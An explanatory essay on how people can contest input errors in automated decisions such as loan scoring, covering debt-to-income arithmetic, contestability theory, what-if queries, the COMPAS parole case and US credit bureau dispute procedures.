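# Contesting the inputs to an AI decision and recomputing the outcome

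## What does it mean to contest the facts behind an automated decision?

Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat or a benefit. The software works from recorded facts about each person, and some of those facts are wrong because they are out of date, mistyped or about somebody else. These mistakes are called input errors. Contestation means challenging a past decision as mistaken to get it reviewed or reversed, and an input error is one of the clearest grounds for doing so.

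### A refusal in numbers

Mortgage lenders commonly look at an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. *What is a debt-to-income ratio?*, a consumer page from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines the ratio as all monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income, meaning income before taxes and other deductions. For example, an applicant who pays $1,800 a month on her debts and earns $6,000 a month has a ratio of 1,800 / 6,000, or 30%. If the lender's file lists her income as $4,000, perhaps because the figure dates from an earlier job, the calculated ratio is 1,800 / 4,000, or 45%. If the lender's limit is 43%, its software refuses her, though it would have approved her on her true income.

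Now suppose that she really earns $4,000 and the file lists $3,500. This error works against her, raising her ratio from 45% to 51.4%, but correcting it doesn't reverse the refusal because both ratios exceed 43%. With debts of $1,800, the ratio reaches 43% at an income of about $4,186, and an error changes the outcome only when the true and recorded incomes fall on opposite sides of that figure. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes the outcome. If she earned $4,200 and the file listed $4,150, the $50 error would cause a refusal.

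Whether an error changes the outcome depends on the limit as much as on the record. The 43% figure was once the US ceiling for general "qualified mortgages", loans that the law presumes the borrower can repay, until the CFPB replaced it with a price-based test in December 2020. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders, lists other ceilings in its *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025): 36% for loans that a person underwrites, rising to 45% for some borrowers, and 50% for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, its automated system. With a 50% limit, the first applicant above passes despite the error in her record, and the second now fails because of hers. Someone has to run the decision again to find out whether an error mattered, because the record alone doesn't show it.

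### Finding, fixing, redoing

Correcting a decision based on a wrong record takes three steps, and people get stuck at every one. Somebody has to find the wrong fact, somebody has to fix it, and the decision-maker has to redo the decision with the corrected fact, which is called recomputation.

Errors in the record are hard to find because an applicant typically knows only the facts she entered herself, and she may have overlooked mistakes even in those. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes some of the ways the record can be wrong: the file isn't updated when an applicant changes jobs, a credit history contains redundant entries, or a public record belongs to another person with the same name.

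Correcting a record depends on whoever holds it. For loans, that is often a credit bureau, a company that collects and sells credit histories. Bureaus get their information from furnishers such as lenders and debt collectors. In its *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, one of the three largest US bureaus, the regulator CFPB found that the company sent most disputes about debts to the furnisher under one or two numeric codes and, in the vast majority of disputes, accepted the furnisher's answer without any review. Equifax neither admitted nor denied this.

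Redoing is also a separate matter, as a coding error at the same company shows. Equifax introduced what the CFPB calls "test code" into a live scoring server, and for three weeks in March and April 2022 it sent lenders some wrong credit scores. According to *Equifax Facing Class Action After ‘Glitch’*, the company told lenders that values such as the number of inquiries in one month and the age of a person's oldest account may have been wrong. Those values are facts about people, in the form the scoring model received. Yet Equifax stated in *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* that the error had not affected the credit reports that consumers can look up, so a borrower who checked her report would have found nothing to dispute.

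Equifax repaired the code on April 6 and supplied lenders with updated scores. On redoing the decisions, it pointed out that bureaus do not make them and advised anyone who had applied for credit in those weeks to contact the lender. It counted fewer than 300,000 people whose scores had moved by 25 points or more, and added that a changed score need not have changed a decision, as the arithmetic above shows. That does not help someone whose decision did change. Nydia Jenkins, a Florida woman, alleged in a lawsuit that a 130-point error had cost her a car loan, The Independent reported. The litigation has ended in a cash settlement. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the class at about four million people, who can claim a share of the fund in return for giving up all claims over the error. The court gave its preliminary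 approval in August 2026, when a new decision on a car loan from 2022 would have been of little use.

Some lenders have a process for correcting the data and then rerunning the decision. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, an underwriter with documented evidence of a material error in the credit data should work with the credit bureau to correct it, then resubmit the case to Desktop Underwriter. If time is short, the lender may underwrite the loan manually. However, the borrower depends on the lender to do this, and the guide says "should" rather than "must". Fannie Mae is stricter about errors that favour the borrower. The lender must underwrite the loan again if extra debt or lower income discovered before closing raises the debt-to-income ratio beyond a set tolerance.

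### Wrong about the person, or wrong given the facts

A refused applicant who calls the decision wrong may mean either that she would have repaid or that the lender's own method should have approved her on her true figures. Freiesleben and colleagues define both meanings using the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| y | What the decision-maker wants to know and cannot observe (1 for yes, 0 for no) | Whether she would repay |
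| x | The person's true features | Income $6,000, debts $1,800 |
| x̃ | Her features as recorded | Income $4,000, debts $1,800 |
| p(x) | The true probability that y = 1, given features x | Her real chance of repaying, judged on income and debts |
| p̂(x̃) | The model's estimate of that probability, from the record | The figure that the lender sees |
| τ | The threshold that the probability must exceed | The lender's appetite for risk |

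The actual decision, written d̂(x̃), is an approval if p̂(x̃) > τ and a refusal otherwise. The normatively correct decision is y, which means lending to those who will repay. The epistemically correct decision, d(x), is the one that the true features warrant, an approval if p(x) > τ. A decision is normatively contestable when d̂(x̃) differs from y, and epistemically contestable when it differs from d(x).

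Suppose τ is 0.85, and the model estimates a repayment probability of 0.78 from the recorded $4,000 and 0.91 from the true $6,000. If the model's estimates are accurate, the refusal is epistemically wrong. If she would have lost her job a year later and defaulted, the refusal happened to be right about her but was still wrong given her features. Conversely, an applicant whose file is accurate and whose probability really is 0.78 may be one of the many in her position who would have repaid. The lender misjudged her, but it made the decision her features warranted, and it accepted some mistakes of this kind when it chose the threshold.

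For input errors, the epistemic standard matters most, because nobody can observe at the time of the decision whether an applicant will repay, and an applicant who is refused the loan never gets the chance to show it. The standard is deliberately modest in that it judges whether a decision is correct by the decision-maker's own aims and threshold. It does not cover objections that the threshold is too harsh or that a lender should not use a certain feature at all. Freiesleben and colleagues choose this standard because most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that stands by its own principles has reason to accept an argument based on them.

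Their theorem on incorrect feature values gives the conditions for a successful challenge. It assumes that the decision model is epistemically correct, so that d̂ = d. If the person can prove that her true features are x rather than x̃, and if d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃), then the decision is epistemically contestable. Since d̂(x) equals d(x) by assumption, the actual decision d̂(x̃), which differs from d̂(x), also differs from d(x).

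The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the model is right. Suppose that people with a true income of $6,000 and debts of $1,800 repay with probability 0.80, not the 0.91 the model predicts. The refusal based on the false $4,000 is then the decision her true features warrant, because the two errors cancel out, and correcting the income would turn a warranted refusal into an unwarranted approval. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that the premise may look strong, but answer that a lender who denies it has to question the model it relies on. That reply seems hard to beat in a dispute, since a lender can scarcely disown its model for one applicant and keep it for the rest. It does not establish that the new decision is the true one, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person (predictive multiplicity). However, the proof needs the model to be right only about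 her true features, which is less than the theorem assumes.

An applicant cannot check from outside whether d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃). Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to learn which personal information went into the decision and to be able to make what-if queries, which show what the model would have decided on input values the person chooses. The first applicant would learn from a query that her case is worth pursuing, and the second would learn that, at this lender, it is not. The query would not reopen either case. EU law partly meets these demands. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the right to an explanation there now means an account of how the person's data led to the result, sufficient for her to check and contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the same right arguably covers what-if queries.

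The formal account covers only yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't cover an input error that raised the interest rate on an approved loan.

### Contestation, recourse and justification

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They use "revoke" broadly, to include a review, correction, reconsideration or rerun. For simplicity, they assume the decision is fully automated. Where an official makes the final decision, the person also needs to know how the official interpreted the model's output.

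Recourse, by contrast, means changing one's real circumstances to get a better decision next time, while accepting the past one as correct. Its usual tool is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For the applicant with $4,000 on file, that change might be lowering her payments by $80 a month, which would have brought her within the 43% limit (1,720 / 4,000). The advice would work, but she would be paying down debt to meet a limit she already cleared by 13 percentage points, and the wrong income would stay on file for the next lender.

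Justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns the use of a system as a whole: whether it is reliable across the population, whether it is fair, and whether the institution should use it at all. Developers and institutions have to show this, whereas in contestation the affected person has to detect the error. Evidence that helps justify a system can be useless for contesting a particular decision, and vice versa. For example, Equifax's statement that most scores did not shift is relevant to the general reliability of its scoring during those weeks, but it doesn't show whether a particular borrower lost a loan.

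Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, enough to reverse the decision. Their definition uses the triggering standard, which requires evidence of a serious possibility of error. What counts as compelling evidence depends on the legal framework or the customs of the trade. In both versions of the loan example, recent payslips that contradict the file would plausibly meet the triggering standard. The payslips show $6,000 against a recorded $4,000 in the first version, and $4,000 against a recorded $3,500 in the second. The review would end in an approval only in the first. The theorem of Freiesleben and colleagues fits the overturn standard, because it requires proof of the true features and a changed result. A review process that required this much proof before it could start would turn away many people with good cases,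 because they cannot run the model themselves.

The two papers differ on how willing the institution will be to cooperate. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial, because an institution that admits an error may lose trust or face liability. Freiesleben and colleagues start from shared aims, as when a bank wants to lend to people who will repay and the applicant is such a person, though they grant that many real settings are less friendly. Disputes over input errors fall somewhere between, because a lender gains from accurate files in general but may still lose staff time and face legal exposure by reopening any given one.

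Huang and Grote give an example close to the one above. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's automated system refuses her over a debt-to-income ratio that is wrong because of a clerical slip, outdated data or a faulty formula. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio. They prefer a simpler remedy, in which the bank confirms the record with her, corrects it, and reruns the application. They claim this guarantees that any error will be found, which is too strong. People overlook mistakes in their own details, and if the formula is at fault, Aisha could approve every figure for income and debt without ever seeing the wrong ratio. The Equifax error was similar, in that the reports were sound but the values computed from them were wrong. The check therefore has to cover the values the model received.

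### Scoring models, language models and agents

The systems so far have mostly been scoring models, which turn a fixed list of recorded values into a number such as a credit score or a probability of repayment. Each input has a named field, so it is clear where to enter a correction, and rerunning the model with one field changed takes little compute.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text from patterns it learned from very large amounts of writing. It can get a fact about a person through retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. It can also draw on parametric memory, which is what the model can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without being given a document. A person could point to a wrong income in a retrieved payslip, but a wrong claim in the weights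 has no field or page of its own to point to.

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in a series of steps, such as searching, calling tools and writing to memory. An input error can spread through these steps before anyone notices it. For example, an agent that reads $4,000 on an old payslip might store the conclusion that the applicant cannot afford the loan, then consult that note weeks later when she asks about a smaller one. Correcting the payslip would not change the note.

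## Can a person find out which facts a scoring system used?

A decision-maker can help someone find an input error by showing her the record, explaining the decision, or answering what-if queries. If the law or the company lets her see the record, she can check each value against what she knows, but the record doesn't show which values mattered. An explanation describes how the model behaves around the recorded values, whether or not they are true. A what-if query shows whether another value would have changed the outcome, but she has to know which value to try. Most technical research has been on explanations, which are the least useful of the three for finding a false record.

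### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common explanation methods and illustrate them on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants using 20 features each.

The search for counterfactual explanations changed one feature at a time and kept the smallest change that reversed the decision. It found that one applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 would have been approved if he had requested 1,382.

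LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) generates artificial inputs similar to the person's own, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each feature's weight in the formula estimates whether it pushes the model's output up or down near this case. For the same applicant, the requested amount had a weight of +0.0614, so asking for more money again appeared to help.

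An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same for nearby inputs. In this example, a simpler model refused an applicant who is labeled a good risk in the data. The Anchor was a checking account in one of two status categories and a loan term above 31 months. The model refused all 83 people in the training data who met both conditions.

A person can compare such explanations with rules of thumb. For example, people who are nearly identical should get the same decision, asking for a bigger loan should not improve the odds, and some qualities, such as ample savings, should be enough for approval. If an explanation conflicts with such a rule, something seems to have gone wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues grant that the rule is correct in the case at hand and ask what the conflict would prove.

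### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues consider all inputs x within a small distance ε of a person's recorded features x̃. They call a decision "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly for at least one of these inputs (d̂(x) ≠ d(x)), and they call the model "somewhere inaccurate" if its probability estimate is wrong for at least one of them (p̂(x) ≠ p(x)). Neither finding implies that the decision about the person is wrong.

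A counterfactual explanation can show that a model treats two neighbouring inputs differently. If both deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't indicate which. A toy example similar to theirs has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, a true probability equal to x, and a threshold of 0.5. The model estimates 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x above it, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses a person at 0.2 and approves her neighbour at 0.26. Both deserve refusal, so the model is wrong about the neighbour, and the person at 0.2 has no grounds to contest her refusal.

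For LIME, the conclusion is even weaker. Suppose a feature should raise the probability but LIME gives it a negative weight. If LIME samples the features independently and its formula's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of that feature's term, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere nearby. But the decision can still be correct. In the toy example, the model estimates 0.8 for a person at 0.6, whose true probability is 0.6. Both probabilities exceed the threshold, and every decision within 0.1 of her is correct.

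The theorem on Anchors assumes a correct rule that calls for approval and an Anchor under which the model refuses all but a share δ of nearby inputs. If more than δ of the nearby inputs satisfy both the rule and the Anchor, the model must be refusing some people who deserve approval. The counterexample meant to show that the person herself may still have no case is less convincing than the other two. It puts her at 0.55, while the rule covers only values below 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply to her. If it did apply and were correct, the decision about her would be wrong, and she could show that from the rule and the decision without an Anchor.

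The German Credit examples don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. The first two used a decision tree with no depth limit, which was 68% accurate. Approving everyone would have been 70% accurate, since 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks. The theorems don't depend on these examples.

All three methods also start from the person's record, so they may not reveal that it is false. If the file lists an income of $4,000, the explanation describes how the model treats people who earn about $4,000. It can describe the model accurately and still give no sign that the applicant earns $6,000. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, likewise object that methods offering counterfactual advice ignore the possibility of incorrect data and leave no room for follow-up questions. Yet they set aside challenges to specific inputs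 as trivial, because such challenges require no change to the model. Correcting an input does leave the model unchanged, but the person still has to find the error first.

### Finding the error by luck

Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual reveals a false record only by luck, because errors fall on fields more or less at random and the method chooses its field for other reasons. In the mortgage example from the previous section, with an income of $4,000 on file, debts of $1,800 and a limit of 43%, the applicant would pass if her debts were $80 lower or her income about $186 higher. These changes are nearly equal in proportion, at 4.4% and 4.7%. A method that picks the smallest proportional change would therefore mention her debts, which the lender has recorded correctly, and she would learn nothing about her income. If it had mentioned an income of $4,186, she would have noticed at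 once that she earns more than that.

Even a counterfactual about the right field exposes an error only if the person's true value meets the stated threshold. An applicant who earns $4,000 but has $3,500 on file would still fall short of the stated $4,186, so the explanation would give them no reason to suspect an error.

Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, and the decision-maker chooses which to provide. Huang and Grote worry that an institution with something to lose will choose one that gives the affected person no grounds for a challenge. They prefer asking the person to confirm the record, which avoids both problems.

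### What affected people ask to see

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had let their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a fictional letter from the city accusing them of an illegal holiday rental and warning of a penalty of up to €21,750. The scenario was based on a risk-scoring system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use as of January 2024.

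All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. They needed the reason to work out whether they had broken a rule, had rented legally with a licence, or had never rented the property out at all. The researchers then showed them an explanation that gave each feature a weight, such as +3.87 for the street code and +0.63 for the floor area, but it did not satisfy them. One participant asked instead, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." The explanation also omitted the recorded values, so someone could learn that floor area had counted against her but not what floor area the city had on file.

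People's other requests depended on how much they knew about AI. Most of those who knew little had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use that information. People with more knowledge asked about the data, and those with experience of AI fairness also wanted details of the model and its development. Many asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. One suggested the city contact people and discuss the reasons before sending any warning, which would amount to checking the record before the decision.

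These reactions came from a small group responding to a hypothetical accusation, so they don't show what people would do with the information in a real dispute. But they suggest that a list of feature weights is a poor substitute for the facts of the case.

### What-if queries

Freiesleben and colleagues define what-if access as the right to see p̂(x), the model's estimated probability, for a limited set of relevant inputs that the person specifies. The person can use a query to test a known error or to detect one in a record she has never seen. If she enters all her true values and the same model that refused her now approves her, the record must contain an error. If the model refuses her again, any errors in the record made no difference to the outcome. Finding the wrong field is harder. If the system lets her replace one recorded value at a time, she may need up to 20 queries for a model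 with 20 features, and if two errors matter only in combination, there are 190 pairs to try. Reading the record takes no queries, so the two kinds of access work best together.

Huang and Grote propose letting a person put several queries of her own to the model. Their proposal covers every ground for contesting a decision, including discrimination, where she may need to test many combinations of characteristics. Because she chooses the queries, the institution has less opportunity to select harmless answers. A case worker who knows the model, the law and earlier disputes would help her decide what to ask. If the number of queries is limited, she might test her most plausible suspicions first or spread her queries across different parts of her life.

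### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes what happens without such access. Glenn Rodríguez had been in prison in New York for 26 years and had a clean disciplinary record for the past decade. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing among its concerns a high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weights on the tool's inputs as trade secrets.

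Rodríguez found an error in his assessment. The evaluator had ticked yes to Question 19, on whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". This contradicted his official record, although the answer was an impression and so not wrong in the same way as an incorrect income.

Rodríguez could not run the model with the answer changed, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when an assessor changed his answer from yes to no. This was good evidence that the answer mattered, but Rodríguez still did not know what his own score would have been, which a single what-if query would have told him. Another account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, emphasizes this gap more, saying that he could not explain the error's effect because he did not have the model's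 weights.

In September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change. Nobody changed it, despite a formal grievance, and Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017 with the same score. This time the board granted him parole, so it is unclear how much the score had counted the first time. He never obtained a corrected assessment or a new decision based on one.

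### What queries would cost

Secrecy like Northpointe's is common in criminal justice. Wexler's law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* describes developers who refuse to tell defendants how their tools work. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that giving people their complete data and access to the model may expose proprietary information. But they argue that the right to contest a decision could become meaningless without this disclosure, and that an institution that cannot support contestation should perhaps not automate the decision.

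Some evidence suggests that secrecy is less necessary than vendors claim. Washington Monthly contrasts TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence, with its main rival, STRmix. TrueAllele's developer resisted disclosure, while the makers of STRmix let defendants examine its source code under a court's protective order and claim 54% of the US market. One company's success doesn't prove that disclosure would work across the industry, but a person contesting an input error needs far less than source code.

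Queries can still reveal a model. If a lender applies a single debt-to-income limit between 0% and 100%, seven yes-or-no answers can locate it within one percentage point, because each answer halves the remaining range. Exact probabilities reveal more. A logistic regression with 20 numerical inputs has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries would recover it. The definition from Freiesleben and colleagues carries more of this risk because it returns p̂(x) rather than only an approval or refusal.

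Loss of privacy is another drawback, since a model's answers may let someone infer sensitive information about other people. Huang and Grote note that protective techniques exist but work only if the number of queries is limited, which also reduces the chance of finding useful evidence. They would balance privacy against access to evidence according to the stakes. They also fear that people who are already well placed will use what they learn to game the system.

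These objections are weaker against queries about input errors than against open-ended access. The person needs to change only the fields she disputes, and an answer of "approved" or "refused" is enough. A lender could allow a few such queries per application without revealing much about its model, although applicants who pooled their answers, as the prisoners did, would learn more.

A person may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows her own life but cannot tell the doctor which parts of it are relevant. The record solves much of this problem for familiar facts such as income, because she only has to recognise what is false. It helps less with values she has never had reason to calculate, and a case worker would be useful for those. Case workers cost money, though, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

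### Models with facts a person can correct

All of this assumes that the model receives named facts. A system that reads a photograph or a scanned letter receives pixels, which nobody can usefully dispute. Concept bottleneck models first predict human-readable facts, called "concepts," from the raw input and then compute the output from those concepts. For example, a model that detects skin cancer might first predict whether a mole has streaks. A doctor who sees no streaks can change that value from 1 to 0 and run the second stage again. The idea is usually credited to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues.

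The same design can apply to decisions about people. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that it covers systems in which a language model answers fixed questions about a case and a rule turns the answers into a decision. In a benefits claim, the questions might be whether the claimant lives alone and whether she has a job. She could dispute either answer, and the rule would produce a new result. (Asking a language model to give its own reasons is a different matter, since its account may not match how it reached the answer.)

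Recent experiments with photographs suggest that corrections can greatly improve accuracy. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy on a bird-recognition task with an incomplete list of concepts rose above 90% once all the listed concepts were correct. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily with each group of corrected concepts. Both papers took their corrections from the true labels, which are more reliable than any corrections available in a real dispute would be.

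Skirzyński and colleagues tested less favourable conditions. Their models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types using body parts as concepts, so the researchers knew the correct rule and could vary everything else. The table gives the standard design's accuracy before any corrections and after unlimited corrections. The simulated expert was right about each concept 80% of the time.

| Concepts | No corrections | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert | Language model |
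|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Those annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The annotators' list, labelled automatically | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Those chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |

With the right concepts, one perfect correction per robot raised accuracy to 91.8%, almost the whole gain. The source of the corrections mattered too. The language model was also right about 80% of the time, but its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Its corrections left the model it was correcting slightly less accurate than before.

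The third row is more worrying, because true corrections reduced accuracy to barely above chance. The cause is leakage. The first stage outputs a probability, such as 0.62, and the second stage can learn to use extra information about the picture that this number carries. A correction replaces the number with 0 or 1 and removes that information. Skirzyński and colleagues checked this by rounding each probability to 0 or 1, which left the model's yes-or-no answers unchanged. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount, and they saw the same drop on two real datasets. A person who made a true correction in such a system could therefore get a worse decision. The theorem on incorrect feature values assumes that the model is right about her true features, and this possibility undermines that assumption.

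The labels on the concepts may have no bearing on what the model computes. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the concept layer is large enough, the second stage can reconstruct the original prediction from it even when the connections into that layer are random.

A reasonable-looking design choice can also make corrections ineffective. When Skirzyński and colleagues barred the model from counting knees against one of the robot types, its accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. But with this restriction, correcting every concept improved the model's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without it. An institution that lets people correct such facts would therefore need to test whether corrections improve its decisions.

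Corrections also cannot add a concept that the designers left out. In the second row of the table, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was not on the list of concepts. Even when every listed concept was correct, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Similarly, if a benefits system has no question about caring for a disabled relative, a claimant who does this has no answer to correct.

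## How do credit report disputes work, and how often do they fix the error?

A person who finds an error in her credit history can ask the credit bureau to correct it. In the US, section 611 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, gives her this right and sets out how the bureau must respond. The CFPB found that Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) puts Experian's monthly total at over a million.

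Those two documents describe the bureaus' dispute handling in unusual detail, but neither is a court's finding. Equifax settled, and Experian denies the allegations in the lawsuit against it.

### One dispute, step by step

Suppose a woman owed $5,000 on a credit card and the card company agreed to settle the debt for $3,000. She paid, and she has a letter from the company confirming the deal, but her credit report still shows $2,000 overdue.

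She starts with the bureau. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises her to explain in writing what is wrong and why, enclose copies of her documents, and also contact the card company. If the error is on all three large bureaus' reports, she should dispute it with each of them. But the law requires these bureaus to run a shared system through which a furnisher that finds an error can tell the others, so one successful dispute may fix all three reports.

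Sometimes the bureau changes the file based on the woman's documents alone. Experian resolves a minority of disputes this way, and Equifax does so only in limited circumstances. Otherwise the bureau usually sends the card company a one-page electronic form through e-OSCAR, a web platform that Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus. The form identifies her, shows the account as the bureau currently reports it, and gives the reason for her dispute as a numeric code. It may also include a line or two of text and copies of her documents.

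The card company checks the account and returns the form with a two-digit code indicating whether the information is accurate, needs changing or should be deleted. This is usually the only communication between the two companies about the dispute. The bureau then updates the file or leaves it unchanged, and writes to the woman.

| What the bureau must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notify the furnisher and pass on all relevant information | 5 business days after receiving the dispute |
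| Finish the reinvestigation | 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends further relevant information in that time |
| Send her the results and a revised report | 5 business days after finishing |
| Describe how it checked the item, if she asks | 15 days after her request |
| Tell her if a deleted item returns to the file | 5 business days after the return |

The bureau may drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the consumer sent too little information to investigate, but it must tell her why and what it needs. If it investigates, it must change or delete any item that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. How much the rule on unverified items helps consumers depends on what counts as verification, and in most disputes the furnisher's two-digit code is enough.

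If the dispute fails, she can add a short statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports that contain the item must say that she disputes it. That may help if a loan officer reads the report, but a scoring model that uses only recorded values will still count the $2,000.

### What the code leaves out

The woman's case depends on the company having accepted $3,000 in full settlement. According to the CFPB, Experian's website gives her no way to select that. Experian tells people who settled a debt to choose "Account paid in full", the same option as for people who paid everything. It then translates her choice into a code meaning that she disputes the account's status. A more precise code for settled accounts exists, but Experian doesn't use it for online disputes. The form that reaches the card company therefore doesn't mention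 the settlement unless someone attached the letter.

The complaint gives other examples from disputes made by phone or post. When people said they had paid an account, Experian used the code "Claims account closed", sometimes for accounts that the report already showed as closed. The furnisher then received a request for a change that had already been made. Experian also used the code for disputes with no specific reason when the consumer had given one.

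The CFPB found similar problems at Equifax. The descriptions offered to people who disputed online covered less than a quarter of the company's internal codes. Its procedures steered the agents who handled calls and letters towards a few generic codes. Agents could add a note for the furnisher, but some notes were "cryptic or garbled".

A document can make up for a vague code only if someone reads it. Equifax accepted only certain kinds of documents as proof. They generally had to show the person's name and address, the full account number and, for some sources, features such as the furnisher's letterhead. Equifax would reject a genuine letter that showed only part of the account number. It did not publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their documents. Its agents also did not read most documents submitted online, which violated its own policy.

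For Huang and Grote, evidence of a serious possibility of error would be enough to trigger a review. Equifax's criteria are closer to their standard for overturning a decision, because a document either settles the matter or has no effect on the bureau's own decision. A letter with half an account number is weak proof that the report is wrong, but it is a good reason to ask the furnisher about the account.

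### How a furnisher confirms its own mistake

At the card company, a clerk or a program opens the account, which shows $5,000 owed, $3,000 received and $2,000 outstanding. The bureau's form also lists $2,000 outstanding, so the company replies that the information is accurate. The error remains because nobody entered the settlement in the company's records, and the check compared those records with the bureau's copy of them.

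This kind of check catches some errors. If the company's records had shown a zero balance and the bureau's file had shown a different amount, the comparison would have exposed the error. But it cannot catch a mistake in the furnisher's own records. Finding that takes outside evidence, such as the letter, a court record or the person's bank statement.

*Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update—2025* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026) describes a larger-scale example, the CFPB's January 2025 order against the car lender American Honda Finance. During the pandemic, the company let customers defer payments and assured them that it would report their accounts as current, but then reported them as delinquent. Checking a dispute against the payment records alone would have confirmed the delinquency, because the customer had not paid, and would have missed the company's promise. The CFPB also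 found fault with how the lender handled disputes, and the order required it to use dispute data to look for root causes. The company agreed to pay $10.3 million in redress and a $2.5 million penalty.

Bureaus often hold information that could expose such mistakes. The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted answers that plainly made no sense, such as an overdue balance larger than the total owed, or a first missed payment a month after the customer had paid the debt down to zero. In some cases, Experian allegedly used fixed rules to alter the furnisher's data until it looked consistent, without asking the furnisher what had gone wrong. It also allegedly did not use bankruptcy records in its own files that supported people's disputes.

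Bureaus have good reasons to ask the furnisher first. The furnisher holds the account records, and a bureau with a million disputes a month has to automate most of them. But the bureaus have spent very little on handling the rest. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes in 2021, according to ProPublica (2026), and those disputes covered 38 million line items. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or roughly half a minute per item in a 2,000-hour working year. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff but didn't say how many. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, blames the bureaus' incentives, because their paying customers are the lenders and debt collectors that supply and use the data.

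### Verified, changed, deleted, returned

The results letter should tell the woman which of these happened. In some letters, Equifax said both that it had verified the disputed information as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that a reinvestigation was still in process when it had ended. The CFPB alleges that Experian sometimes told people only that an item "was either updated or deleted". A person who doesn't know whether the bureau fixed the error can't judge whether to dispute it again or whether it is worth going back to the lender.

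A bureau can also change a file without correcting it. The CFPB alleges that between February 2019 and February 2020, Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts because it had not finished checking them within 30 days, then processed the disputes later and put some of the information back. For the woman with the card, deletion would remove the false $2,000 but also her years of on-time payments. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly deleted his mortgage history and refused to restore it. Lenders then turned him down for having too few years of credit, although he had been paying the mortgage for a decade.

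Deleted information can also come back. By law, a bureau may reinsert an item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell the person. Suppose the bureau deletes the $2,000 debt, and the card company sells it to a debt collector, which reports it under its own name. Experian allegedly stops only the original furnisher from reporting the debt again, and it does not compare details such as the original creditor or the date of the first missed payment. Equifax generally looked for an exact match between certain fields, so a debt reported by a new furnisher could get past its check too. Neither company asked for certification or notified the person when it failed to recognise a deleted debt.

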